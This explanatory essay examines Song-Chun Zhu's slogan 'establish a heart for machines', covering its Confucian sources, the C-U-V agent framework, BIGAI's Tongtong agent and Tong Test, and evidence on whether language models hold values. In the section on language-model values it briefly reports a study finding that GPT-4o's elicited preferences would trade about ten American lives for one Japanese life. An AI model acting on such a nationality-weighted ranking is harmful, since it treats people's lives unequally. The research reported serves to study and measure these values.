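# Song-Chun Zhu's call to "give machines a heart" and its use of Chinese philosophy

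## The slogan, its author and the words it borrows

The Chinese computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) sums up his research programme in the phrase "establish a heart for machines" (为机器立心). Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), believes that a machine will not be fully intelligent until it has its own purposes and values. He thinks Chinese philosophy, which has long debated what the heart is and does, is the right place to learn how to conceive of them. BIGAI has built a simulated child, Tongtong (通通), as a first attempt. Most large AI companies take a different approach, and an obvious worry about Zhu's is that a machine with its own values might have bad ones.

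Zhu briefly explained the phrase in July 2026 to the Tencent journalist Xiaojing (晓静, 2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*. He said that establishing a heart for machines means letting an agent (a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) have internal goals, value judgement and a structure for understanding others. His explanation does not include emotion, which is likely the first thing an English reader would take from the word "heart".

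The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Zhu has defined in two ways within a few months. In an essay of October 2026, it is a system that can learn, reason and decide across fields and do any cognitive task at least as well as people. This is roughly how the rest of the field uses the term. The definition in the July interview was stricter, also requiring that AGI set its own tasks and that internal values drive its behaviour. Under that definition, a machine without a heart is not AGI however much it can do, so the definition itself partly settles whether general intelligence needs values.

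Zhu adds that those values must agree with human values and social norms. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for making an AI system's goals and conduct agree with what people value. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, describe it as the dominant approach in the ethical governance of AI. Zhu objects to large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions and act as agents.

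### Zhang Zai's line

Zhu's slogan adapts a line by Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who set scholars four tasks: to establish a heart for heaven and earth (为天地立心), to secure the people in their lives, to continue the interrupted learning of the sages, and to open the way to peace for all ages. A blog post, *張載的"橫渠四句"是毒草?* (2025), calls these lines the mottos of conscientious Chinese intellectuals. Zhu's phrase replaces "heaven and earth" with "machines" in the first line and keeps the other characters.

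Zhu's slogan boldly puts machines in the place of heaven and earth. On a common reading of Zhang Zai, heaven and earth have no purposes of their own, and people of learning supply them. If the parallel holds, the engineer takes the scholar's role, and the machine, like heaven and earth, is vast and orderly but has no aim until someone provides one. It is hard to tell whether Zhu means the comparison to go that far. The October essay, which first appeared in the *People's Daily* and was carried by China Military Online (中国军网) as *以中国之思想，创世界之科技*, explains the slogan without mentioning Zhang Zai. The older thinkers Zhu has named in explaining the heart are Wang Yangming and Zhu Xi, who lived after Zhang Zai. The link to Zhang Zai therefore rests on the wording alone, though the line is so famous that the wording is good evidence.

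### One word for heart and mind

The Chinese word is *xin* (心), which has no English equivalent. Shen Shunfu traces its history in *心脏与心灵* (沈, 2026). The character began as a drawing of the heart, which early Chinese thinkers believed both kept the body alive and did the thinking. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, listed the heart's wish for ease alongside the eye's wish for colour, called the heart the ruler of the body, and credited it with knowing. The old medical classic *Huangdi Neijing* describes the heart as the sovereign among the organs and the source of intelligence. Zhang Zai's definition fits this pattern, since he says we speak of a heart where inborn nature joins with awareness.

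This is why Shen objects to the translation "mind". Since Descartes, European philosophers have often used "mind" to mean a thinking thing that takes up no space and could in principle exist without a body. Shen finds no such thing in the Chinese tradition, where the heart that reasons is a physical heart, its thoughts carry the body's energies, and thinking always has a certain warmth. A reader who sees "establish a mind for machines" will picture a reasoning engine, which is close to the opposite of what Zhu wants to add.

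"Heart" has the opposite fault. It keeps the body and desire but leaves out thought, so in English the slogan can sound like a plea for kinder robots. Many scholars write "heart-mind", which is accurate enough but presents as two things what Chinese has never separated. The blogger who quoted Zhang Zai's lines gave up on translating them and asked the chatbot DeepSeek, which translated the first as "ordain conscience", keeping only the moral sense.

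Even Chinese readers may understand the word in more than one way. In *The Contemporary Cognitive Value of Differentiating Between “Heart” and “Brain”*, Wang Qian argues that modern Chinese confuses "heart" and "brain" because scholars translated Western brain science with the vocabulary of their own culture. The confusion also appears in Zhu's publicity. In March 2025 the journal *Science* ran a feature, supported by BIGAI, with the English title "AI gets a mind of its own". BIGAI then republished it in two languages as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, and in the Chinese version AI gets its own "thought" (思想). In the same feature, Zhu cites Wang Yangming's school, the "Teachings of the Heart", for the view that reality comes from how our "minds" perceive.

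For Zhu, the heart is above all an agent's system of values. This view has support in Chinese tradition. Shen quotes the twentieth-century scholar Xu Fuguan, who held that Chinese culture found the root of life's value in the workings of this one part of the body. But Shen's main thesis is a problem for anyone who wants to give a computer a heart, because it treats the heart as flesh, which a computer lacks. Zhu gets more help from Wang Yangming, who remarked that the heart cannot be only the lump of flesh, since a dead man still has the lump but neither sees nor hears. Shen takes this to mean that a living organ shows itself in its activity, not that the heart isn't bodily. Zhu needs the stronger reading, in which anything that performs the heart's functions has a heart.

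### From image data to BIGAI

Zhu's doubts about data came from collecting a great deal of it. According to *‘I have to do it’* (Thu Thao and Ngo, 2025), Zhu was born in Hubei province in 1968, took a doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and spent eighteen years at the University of California, Los Angeles, working on computer vision, using statistical methods to get machines to interpret images. In 2004 Zhu co-founded the Lotus Hill Institute in Hubei to build datasets. The feature that BIGAI republished credits Zhu with creating the world's first large annotated image dataset there in 2005, with people labelling what the pictures showed.

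By 2010 Zhu had closed the institute, convinced that big datasets and machine learning would not be enough for real intelligence. Two years later, Geoffrey Hinton's neural network won a competition based on ImageNet, the dataset of Fei-Fei Li, who had attended a workshop at Lotus Hill and later counted Zhu among her influences. That victory set off the boom in deep learning. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," Zhu wrote to David Mumford, the mathematician who had supervised Zhu's doctorate at Harvard. One can see Zhu as a pioneer who recognized the method's limits before others did, or as a researcher who gave up on it just before it began to work. Zhu later criticized large language models on much the same grounds.

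Zhu moved back to China in August 2020, after nearly 28 years in the United States. Thu Thao and Ngo mention several reasons, including trouble with research funding after an earlier grant from Huawei drew suspicion. Zhu told a friend that China was offering resources the United States never would. The official biography in the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) dates both his return and the founding of BIGAI to September 2020. Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the institute as a non-profit supported by the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. BIGAI's *About Us* gives its mission as pursuing a unified theory of artificial intelligence and creating general intelligent agents "for lifting humanity", and its method as "small data, big tasks".

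### The phrase since 2023

Zhu had spoken publicly of a heart for machines by August 2023, in an interview with Tian Wei for CGTN, the international channel of Chinese state television. In CGTN's published summary, *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI*, Zhu says the future of AI depends on building a "heart" for the machine and gives the word two meanings. One is a value system, following Wang Yangming, because a machine without needs does not know what to do. The other is the learning process, for which Zhu cites Zhu Xi's concept of "texture". This is very probably *li* (理), usually translated in philosophy as "principle", which originally meant the grain in a piece of jade. The heart seems to have covered both values and learning in 2023, unless the summary merged two separate ideas, but by 2026 Zhu treated principle separately, as a counterpart to the heart.

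On 10 March 2024 Zhu used the phrase while speaking to reporters in the Great Hall of the People. Zhu is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, which was holding its annual session. CCTV News (央视新闻), in *委员通道丨朱松纯:通用人工智能是新质生产力的典型代表* (2024), reported Zhu's message that the key to AGI lay in establishing a "heart" for machines. In the examples given, Tongtong might one day pour tea for the elderly, tidy their rooms and keep them company.

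This does not show that Zhu invented the phrase, and others were using similar images. In May 2024 two philosophers at Nanjing University, Zhang and Yu (张 and 俞, 2024), called in *机器无心人有心* ("Machines have no heart, but people do") for China's AI products to have a "Chinese heart". The resemblance to Zhu is partly superficial. Zhang and Yu deny that people can create consciousness by means of machines, and the heart they want to install comes from the people who choose the data and design the algorithms, whereas Zhu wants the machine to have a heart of its own.

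The phrase became a book title in 2025, and Zhu used it as the title of a talk on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, a large annual industry gathering in Shanghai. Zhu had last appeared there in 2019. The talk's subtitle referred to a cognitive architecture and a value system for AGI. Xiao (肖, 2026) reported in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* that Zhu told the audience a thousand years of Chinese inquiry into the heart pointed to a technical route different from Western reductionism. The *People's Daily* essay followed in the autumn, and the copy on China Military Online appeared on 25 October.

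In that essay, the slogan means giving AI a complete cognitive architecture as well as a system of values. A few paragraphs later, Zhu uses a narrower definition and simply equates heart with values. The broader meaning is closer to the old Chinese word for heart, which refers to one organ that both thinks and wants, though the narrower meaning is easier to express mathematically.

### Two books and a second slogan

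Zhu usually pairs the phrase with a similarly worded one, 为人文赋理, "give the humanities principle". The first slogan is about giving machines something from Chinese thought, and the second is about using the study of machines to give Chinese thought a mathematical form.

Zhu grew up in the Chinese countryside with Confucian ethics, then lived in America for decades. In the essay, Zhu describes coming to notice that people in China are proud of their civilisation as a whole, but dismiss particular doctrines, such as yin and yang or the teachings on heart and human nature, as superstition or empty talk when they judge them by modern science. Zhu blames the lack of a strict mathematical system. That diagnosis is open to dispute, since a doctrine can be precise and still be false, and putting yin and yang into equations would not by itself show that they describe anything.

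Each slogan has its own book. Zhejiang Science and Technology Press published the two as a set, with a preface by Hao Ping, the Party secretary of Peking University. On Cheers Publishing's (湛庐文化) sales page, *为机器立心*, Hao says that *Establish a Heart for Machines* sets out a technical route to AGI, while *Give the Humanities Principle* uses mathematical models from AI research to analyze and interpret traditional Chinese philosophy.

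In the first part of the first book, Zhu addresses what he regards as confusions about AGI, including the belief that large language models are already on the way to it, and argues that heart and principle are not opposed. The second part is a roadmap labelled "1238": one unified framework, two systems that must each be complete, three basic features of AGI, and eight key problems, among them self-awareness, social intelligence and value alignment. Zhu then presents BIGAI's own products, starting with Tongtong, and closes with an appendix on grading an AI system's abilities and values.

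*Give the Humanities Principle* has three volumes. Zhu describes the first as the theoretical core. It applies mathematical logic and cognitive models to the *Book of Changes*, ancient number diagrams, and Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought, using a scheme he calls the "five-coloured threads". In the other two volumes, which are more personal, Zhu recalls his studies and research and reflects on how individuals and governments might balance heart and principle in an age of intelligent machines.

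A claim about agents ties the books together. In the essay on China Military Online, Zhu writes that any agent, whether a person or a whole civilisation, can be described by two sets of functions, one for principle and one for heart.

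## Heart as value, principle as ability: the scheme behind the slogan

Zhu uses U for the principle functions and V for the heart functions. The technical papers add a third part, C, which connects the two. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026, with Zhu as last author) gives the fullest account. It treats an agent as a point in a space made up of C, U and V, and the agent's experience as a path through that space.

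### The three letters

U is a set of skills, U = {u₁, u₂, …, u_N}. Each skill is a function that takes a scene x, which is whatever the agent can currently observe, and returns a signal, such as the names of the objects in view. Recognising a stove, moving an arm and guessing what another person intends are all skills. Each skill has adjustable parameters, and the agent's "activated" U contains only the skills it performs above some threshold of accuracy.

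V is a list of dimensions along which things can go better or worse for the agent, or for others it cares about. Zhu and his colleagues sort these dimensions into three levels. V0 covers the agent's own interests, such as health, a full stomach and comfort. V+ covers dealings between individuals, such as belonging, reputation and responsibility, and V++ covers the values of groups, such as the rule of law. Agents move up to a level once they have largely satisfied the one below it, much as in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

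C is the cognitive architecture. It chooses which values to pursue and which skills to use, then represents the scene as a "parse graph" and makes a plan. A parse graph is a network whose nodes are things or people and whose links are relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". C also includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, "value" means the reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given rule for choosing actions. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from V, which doesn't depend on any particular task and can include a preference for blue over red.

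Zhu and his colleagues call the members of U "potential functions", but in the *People's Daily* essay Zhu says the letter stands for "Utility". This is confusing because economists use "utility" for how strongly someone prefers an outcome, which belongs to V in Zhu's scheme.

### A baby on the floor

Peng and colleagues ask whether a household agent would ignore a crying baby just because nobody had trained it to respond. They don't work out the answer, but He and colleagues work through a similar case step by step, a hungry agent in a kitchen, and the same steps apply to the baby. The table leaves out the trained parameters of the last three functions.

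| Step | Function | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose values | V_select(V; θ_agent) | Responsibility for others comes ahead of finishing the washing-up |
| Choose skills | U_select(U, V_select, x) | Seeing, guessing what a baby wants, lifting and carrying |
| Describe the scene | PG_Gen(x, U_select) | Baby on the floor, crying; bottle on the counter |
| Imagine a better scene | PG_PlanGen(x, U_select, V_select) | Baby held, fed and calm |

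θ_agent stands for the agent's profile, which records how much weight the agent gives to each value. The task is to get from the scene in the third row to the one in the fourth.

Peng and colleagues write a task as T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of states, φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}, where the functions fᵢ measure features of the situation and the numbers tᵢ are the required results. The target "the baby is calm and in someone's arms" covers countless states, and reaching any of them completes the task. The features must be chosen carefully, because if the only one were whether the baby is crying, sedating it would count as success. Once the agent has its task, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the actions.

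U supplies the knowledge that this is a baby, that crying babies are often hungry, and that the bottle holds milk. With U alone, the agent could describe the room accurately and predict more crying, but it would have no reason to move. V supplies that reason and determines what the task is. An agent with the same skills that cared mostly about its own comfort might shut the door to block out the noise. Although nobody assigned the task, somebody chose the agent's starting values or the experience from which it learned them.

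### Growth and its limits

Values also drive learning in this scheme, since an agent picks up skills that help it get what it values. He and colleagues give the example of monkeys, which can physically rub sticks together but see no value in fire. Their learning stops because V has stopped growing. The paper uses the term "stopping problem" for the question of where an agent's development ends, by analogy with the halting problem for Turing machines.

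To study it, He and colleagues write the agent's development as a differential equation, d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t). In the simplest case, the rate of change is a fixed symmetric matrix A multiplied by the current state, so the state at time t is e^(At) times the starting state. They show that the state settles down if all the eigenvalues of A are negative. This is correct, but it holds for any system of this form, whatever C, U and V stand for. The state also settles at zero in every coordinate, which is hard to interpret as a mature mind.

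Their other results, on systems that move downhill on an energy surface, are just as general. None of the proofs depends on the difference between a skill and a value. Researchers can therefore use the framework to describe agents precisely, but they have not yet learned anything specific about agents from the mathematics. The paper reports no experiments.

He and colleagues also define two standards that a complete agent should meet. "Cognitive completeness" means that it can form any parse graph a person might form of a scene. "Task completeness" means that it can find every future scene that would increase its chosen values, and a way to reach each one. They limit cognitive completeness to "reasonable" human understanding, which excludes, for instance, dismantling the kitchen. But deciding what is reasonable is partly a value judgement, so cognitive completeness also depends on values.

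### What Zhu Xi and Wang Yangming taught

The two thinkers Zhu relies on were Neo-Confucians, part of a revival of Confucian thought that began in the eleventh century and borrowed heavily from Buddhism. For Neo-Confucians, a thing's principle covers both how it works and how it ought to be. The principle of a boat includes the fact that it travels on water, and the principle of being a son includes caring for one's parents.

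Zhu Xi (1130–1200) taught that people come to grasp principle by investigating things (格物). Du Sifan (杜, 2026), in *玄、理之间*, quotes an earlier version from Cheng Yi, whose work Zhu Xi built on. Cheng says that everything has its principle and that one must pursue it fully, whether by reading, judging people past and present, or handling affairs properly. The purpose was to become a better person, though some of this resembles science. Zhu Xi believed that the heart already contains principle and needs this study to see it clearly.

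Wang Yangming (1472–1529) tried the method as a young man. He spent seven days looking at bamboo to find its principle, but made himself ill without finding it. He later decided he had been looking in the wrong place, and taught that the heart is principle (心即理). The principle of caring for one's parents, for example, lies in the child's heart and not in the parents. Liu (2024), in *The metaphysical as the ethical*, takes Wang to mean that the human mind is the only foundation of moral principles, and notes that people have disputed the claim since Wang's own time. In Du's account, Wang turned the investigation of things into correcting what is wrong in one's own heart.

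Wang eventually united these ideas in the concept of innate moral knowing (*liangzhi*, 良知), the heart's own ability to tell right from wrong. He taught that people should spend their lives "extending" it (致良知), acting on it in everything they do and not letting selfish desires get in the way.

One of Wang's examples resembles the case of the crying baby. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. The feeling would not come from wanting to please the parents or win praise, or from disliking the child's cries. Wang said that the heart knows this pity naturally and need not look for it outside itself.

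### How well the equation fits

In the equation in Zhu's *People's Daily* essay, U represents principle and covers the models of natural science and the ethical norms of social science. V represents heart and covers value judgements about oneself, others, the group, the nation and humanity.

Zhu has sometimes used "heart" for more than V. In the 2023 CGTN interview, it also covered learning, which he linked to Zhu Xi. In *为人文赋理:从通用人工智能视角看中国思想* (2024), the heart again had two parts: the value system (V), which Zhu matched with Wang's innate moral knowing, and the cognitive architecture (C), which he matched with the "heart" of Chan (Zen) Buddhism.

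The equation is a problematic interpretation of Wang because it needs heart and principle to be separate. Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues point out that land and sea animals can share survival values while knowing very different things, so V can stay the same while U changes. Wang was trying to remove this kind of division. Zhang Hongchen (張鴻辰, 2026), in *純乎天理之極*, traces Wang's position to dissatisfaction with the way Zhu Xi's philosophy made things "two", and describes the result as one moral heart that holds all the main concepts together. U and V do work together in every action and shape each other's growth, as Song-Chun Zhu could reply, but they remain two parts. The scheme is closer to Zhu Xi, who believed that the heart contains principle but is not identical to it.

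Ethical norms are also hard to place in the scheme. Zhu puts them under U in the essay, and Peng and colleagues likewise treat understanding social rules as part of U. But He and colleagues list etiquette and the rule of law among the values in V, and say the agent's profile can also contain social norms. One sensible solution would be for U to hold the knowledge that a norm exists and for V to determine whether the agent cares about it, since an anthropologist can understand a taboo without sharing it. Zhu Xi would probably have accepted norms as a kind of principle. But Song-Chun Zhu's scheme allows an agent to know ethical norms without caring about them, and Wang would have denied that this was moral knowledge, because he held that someone who knows about duty to parents but doesn't practise it does not yet really know it.

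Zhu differs most from Wang on where values come from. For Wang, moral knowing is innate, and each person must extend their own. In the essay, Zhu writes of using the humanistic spirit to extend innate moral knowing *for* AI. He and his colleagues propose "predefining clear values and principles" and having AI learn further values from experienced agents, as children learn by imitating their parents.

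One could reasonably reply that values built in at the start are innate to the machine. Peng and colleagues want AGI to begin with the same basic value dimensions as people, so that it can learn individual people's preferences from limited contact. This resembles an inborn moral capacity. But for Wang, innate moral knowing is always good, even when selfishness obscures it, whereas V can contain any value, including one that favours giving sharp scissors to toddlers. The framework explains how values lead to action, but something outside it has to make those values good.

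V also includes drives such as hunger that Neo-Confucians wanted the moral heart to govern. They did not object to hunger itself. Zhu Xi regarded eating as part of heavenly principle and craving fine flavours as selfish desire. But He and colleagues put appetite and responsibility in the same value system, and describe people as turning to others once their own interests are "sufficiently met". Mencius's onlooker feels alarm for the child whether or not his own needs are met. The paper also quotes Confucius's remark that the superior man understands what is right and the small man what is profitable. It uses the remark to illustrate how values differ between individuals, whereas Confucius meant that the superior man was better.

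The best defence of Zhu is that he is borrowing from these philosophers, not writing a commentary on them. On this looser reading, principle is whatever an agent has to learn about the world and society, and heart is what moves it from within. Zhu Xi contributes the idea that there is an order to discover, and Wang the idea that moral motivation comes from inside, so it makes sense that Zhu cited both when he explained the heart in 2023. The division also has some classical support. Shen's *论传统儒家二元认知模式* describes traditional Confucian knowing as a relation between the heart, which knows, and the thing or principle it knows. However, a heart that knows already has much of the function Zhu assigns to U, so Shen's account supports having two sides more than it supports reducing the heart to values.

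The looser reading is fair, but it gives Chinese philosophy a smaller role in the science than the slogan suggests. Peng and colleagues base their levels of value on Maslow and other modern psychologists, and the reference list of He and colleagues includes no work of Chinese philosophy. Their equations would also work the same if V were not called the heart.

### Tongtong and its test

BIGAI presents Tongtong, its simulated girl, as this scheme put into practice. In the abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu says that Tongtong's own value system, "with desires and goals", generates its plans and actions. The abstract doesn't list the desires. The theory calls for drives like its V0 values of satiety, comfort and cleanliness, but we can't tell from this which drives BIGAI has programmed.

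Tongtong has gone from version 1.0 to 3.0. In a June 2026 speech, *科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩*, Zhu reported improvements in eight areas, including reasoning, movement and social intelligence. According to the *People's Daily* essay, the three rounds of development took nearly two years. Tongtong's surroundings grew from a small room to a household of six, a kindergarten and then a town. Zhu says Tongtong's values also widened, from "I" to "we".

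The Tong Test is meant to measure both U and V. Peng and colleagues divide ability into vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning, each with five levels. They add five levels of value, from survival needs to the good of the group. An agent's level in each area is the level of the hardest tasks it can complete, giving six numbers in all. Clearing a table might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in motor skills.

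To test values, the examiners give the agent no instructions and watch what it does. If it moves a cup away from the edge of a table, they take this as a sign that it values safety. The inference is weak on its own, since an agent might have learned to tidy cups without caring about safety, or might care but fail to notice the cup. Peng and colleagues recommend generating new scenes for every test, which makes the answers harder to memorise but does not show why the agent acted.

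There is less published evidence for the claims about Tongtong's age than for the design of the test. In his 2025 abstract, Zhu says that the Tong Test put Tongtong at the level of a three- to four-year-old. Zhu's own group developed both the agent and the test. In the June 2026 speech, he raised the level to five or six years without naming a test, and the eight areas of ability he mentioned do not match the six scores in the published design. Converting such scores into an age would also require knowing how children of each age perform. Peng and colleagues drew on child development milestones to set their levels, but their paper is a proposal and reports no scores for children or machines.

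Even if Tongtong is comparable to a five-year-old, it falls short of AGI as Zhu defined it in October, because a five-year-old cannot do every cognitive task as well as an adult. The feature republished by BIGAI nonetheless calls Tongtong the world's first AGI agent.

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to assess. Song Yajuan of Guangming Online reported in July 2026 that Tongtong had ranked first overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and had beaten GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six tasks. Song Yajuan did not say who ran the evaluation or what the tasks were. OpenAI had released GPT-5 nearly a year earlier, in August 2025.

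To compare a language model with an agent that has a simulated body, Peng and colleagues propose an adapter for the Tong Test that supplies whatever abilities the model lacks. If the evaluation worked this way, GPT-5's results would have depended partly on the adapter's quality.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard environments are useful for evaluating unfinished systems, provided people don't treat them as definitive measuring devices. In his view, general intelligence is not defined as precisely as temperature is.

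Outsiders can examine the design of the Tong Test and the theory behind C, U and V. *TongSIM* (2025) also describes a simulated environment for training and evaluating embodied agents on tasks ranging from navigation to living in a simulated society. To judge the claims about Tongtong, outsiders would still need its value functions and its task-by-task results, which neither Peng and colleagues nor He and colleagues provide.

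## Why Zhu says intelligence needs values of its own, and what this says against large models

In Zhu's view, intelligence starts from what an agent wants. The published text of his July 2026 speech describes it as active exploration driven by internal values, as opposed to the passive fitting of outside data. Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match a large set of examples, which is how language models first learn to predict text. Zhu's case against relying on it runs roughly as follows:

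1. A general agent must set its own tasks in an open world, where nobody can list them in advance.
2. To set a task, an agent needs an internal ranking of outcomes, which is V.
3. Fitting data does not produce such a ranking.

If all three are true, making language models larger will not turn them into AGI.

Zhu expresses the first premise with an everyday phrase, "seeing what needs to be done" (眼里有活儿), which Chinese speakers use to describe someone who, for example, clears the table without being asked. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for the state-run outlet Economic View, lists it among Zhu's requirements for general AI. The second premise is the role of V in the CUV framework. On the third, Xiao (肖) reports Zhu's claim that large models only match patterns in text and have no motive of their own, so they can never answer "why should I do this?"

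### The parrot and the crow

Zhu made most of this argument in a long 2017 essay, before there were large language models in the present sense. The English edition, *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, compares two birds of similar size. One, the parrot, repeats whatever it hears often enough. Zhu likened it to the chatbots of the time, which produced sentences but could not connect them with objects, people or causes.

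Researchers observed this wild crow in Japan. It cannot crack a nut by dropping it, so it leaves the nut on the road for cars to crush. Fetching the pieces from moving traffic could kill it, so the crow watches a junction, learns that cars stop when the lights change, and picks a wire above a crossing. It drops the nut onto the crossing, waits for a car to crush it and then for the pedestrian light, and walks out to eat. Zhu notes that the crow does this alone, with very little data and a brain that runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

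The reasoning in this story is Zhu's interpretation of the crow's behavior. Most of it concerns cause and effect, which he would now put under U. Only the crow's wanting the nut without being told to concerns values.

Zhu called the dominant method in AI "big data for small tasks", in which researchers train a model on huge numbers of examples for one narrow task, such as recognising faces. He proposed "small data for big tasks", in which many tasks shape the system and each needs only a few examples. He admitted that nobody knew how many tasks people have or how to describe the full range.

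Zhu also considered the objection that a crow may need little data only because evolution has already gone through so much of it. He answered by separating evolution, culture and the individual's lifetime, and said that AI research usually deals only with the lifetime. But this concedes a lot, because if evolution gave the crow its values, then a long process of trial and selection can produce values where there were none. The third premise then has to be about fitting text in particular, not about training in general.

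### Values from chairs and laundry

The essay's section on values borrows from economics. It describes a person's values as a function that assigns a higher number to whatever the person prefers, and an observer can work out this function from the person's choices. No such function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a circle that Zhu called a "whirlpool".

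To show how a machine might learn values, Zhu put different chairs and stools in his office and laboratory and recorded where his students sat. Two doctoral students then simulated bodies in various postures and calculated the pressure on six body parts, which gave a comfort curve for each part. In another example, a robot learns to fold clothes by watching people. It treats a crumpled garment as the foot of a hill and a folded one as the summit, and each good fold is a step up. Zhu added that when many agents with values live together, norms emerge as a temporary balance between competition and cooperation.

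In both examples the machine still gets the values by fitting data, although the datasets are small and record what people do instead of what they write.

According to Xiaojing (晓静), Zhu's 2025 book *Establish a Heart for Machines* calls the large language model a "brain in a vat" (缸中之脑), after the thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank and fed artificial signals. On this view, the model can talk, but its words have no real link to the world. This objection is about understanding, and it does not support the third premise, because a brain in a vat could still want things. Tongtong also receives only artificial signals. Zhu could answer that the simulation at least gives Tongtong objects to handle and people to deal with, so that the word "cup" refers to something it can pick up.

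### Must a general agent set its own tasks?

The first premise is partly true by definition, because Zhu's stricter account of AGI requires a system to set its own tasks. He may not see this as a problem, since he told Xiaojing that being useful in industry is different from being AGI.

A more interesting, factual version of the claim is that no system can do the full range of human work unless it finds its own tasks. A household robot would be little help if it waited for an instruction about every spill, but it could notice spills on its own while serving a purpose that somebody else gave it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. One engineer could hardly have assigned every step, but a person set the overall goal.

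Zhu needs the stronger claim that a general agent must also set the overall goal. People do this, and a machine that never did would lack something people have, but it is less clear that it would lack intelligence. One could just as well say that it lacked independence, and many people would prefer a machine without it.

### Does setting tasks take values?

The second premise is the safest of the three, and it can be supported without Chinese sources. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason alone never motivates action. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding programs for curiosity, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked on "intrinsic motivation" ever since. Zhu's own essay relied mainly on evolution and economists' utility functions.

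Its section on language draws a Chinese idea about morality from the ancient form of the character for virtue (德), which Zhu reads as a heart at a crossroads under ten watching eyes. He concludes that a robot should consider how people will judge an action before taking it. This idea concerns which choices are acceptable and doesn't address whether an agent needs a ranking at all.

How rich the ranking must be is more debatable. An agent that seeks only novelty already sets itself tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, a paper from BIGAI and two universities, that gathering information still serves a predefined objective, whereas an autonomous agent acts to maintain values such as "stewardship". Their own agent's values are also predefined, since the designers list and weight them. But a richer list does change behaviour, because an agent that seeks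 only novelty has no reason to wash the same cup every day.

### Do language models already have values?

The argument depends most on the third premise, and there is now evidence against it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two events at a time, made it choose one, and repeated the question with the order swapped. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. Each outcome's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability that the model prefers x to y is

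P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two outcomes have the same mean, the choice is a coin toss, and it becomes more predictable as the means move apart. If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

The team measured how often preferences went in a circle, which is Zhu's whirlpool. Random answers would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The utilities also predicted larger models' choices better, and the researchers could estimate these utilities from a model's internal activity with a simple linear method. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

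These models have values by the standard of Zhu's 2017 essay, which infers values from consistent choices. The values also became more coherent with scale, though the third premise suggests they would not. Nobody seems to have chosen them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They suspect that models converge on similar values because their training texts overlap.

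Zhu could reply that a ranking produced on request is not a motive. A model trained on enough human writing can reproduce how people rank outcomes without having those preferences itself. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and in the open questions even the largest models often named something other than their top-ranked option.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tests agents on 4,335 tasks that bring values into conflict, across 394 simulated environments. It found that the same model, GPT-5.4 in the main illustration, can show very different priorities when it acts as an agent than when it answers questions, so a questionnaire is a poor guide to what an agent will do. But the agents do show value tendencies when they act, which conflicts with Zhu's premise.

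AI companies also no longer leave a model's values to whatever it absorbs from text. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" that describes the character and values it wants them to have. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and uses it in training. Training on stated values does not prove that a model holds them, but the companies now do much more than fit text, so Zhu could be right about fitting text and still be wrong about their products.

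### BIGAI's value-driven agents use language models

Researchers at BIGAI have themselves built value-driven agents on top of large language models. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe D2A, an agent with desires such as social contact, personal fulfilment and self-care. At each step, the agent assesses how well its current state meets those desires, proposes several activities and picks the one that fits best. It relies on a language model to do this, and it runs in Concordia, a text-based simulator. Wang and colleagues report that its daily activities were more rational than those of other agents based on language models.

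The researchers added a list of desires and a loop to a language model that had responded only to prompts, and it began choosing its own activities. This weakens the reply that a language model's ranking has no effect until someone asks for it, because any value function also needs a program to consult it.

Zhang and colleagues go further with ValuePlanner, which runs in BIGAI's TongSim household. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values and adapt them to an agent that lives alone. They drop power, tradition and universalism, split security in two, merge benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", and turn self-direction into "enrichment", the satisfaction of everyday rituals. The seven resulting values owe nothing explicit to Chinese philosophy. The agent tries to maximise

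ΔV(τ) = Σₜ wᵀΔVₜ.

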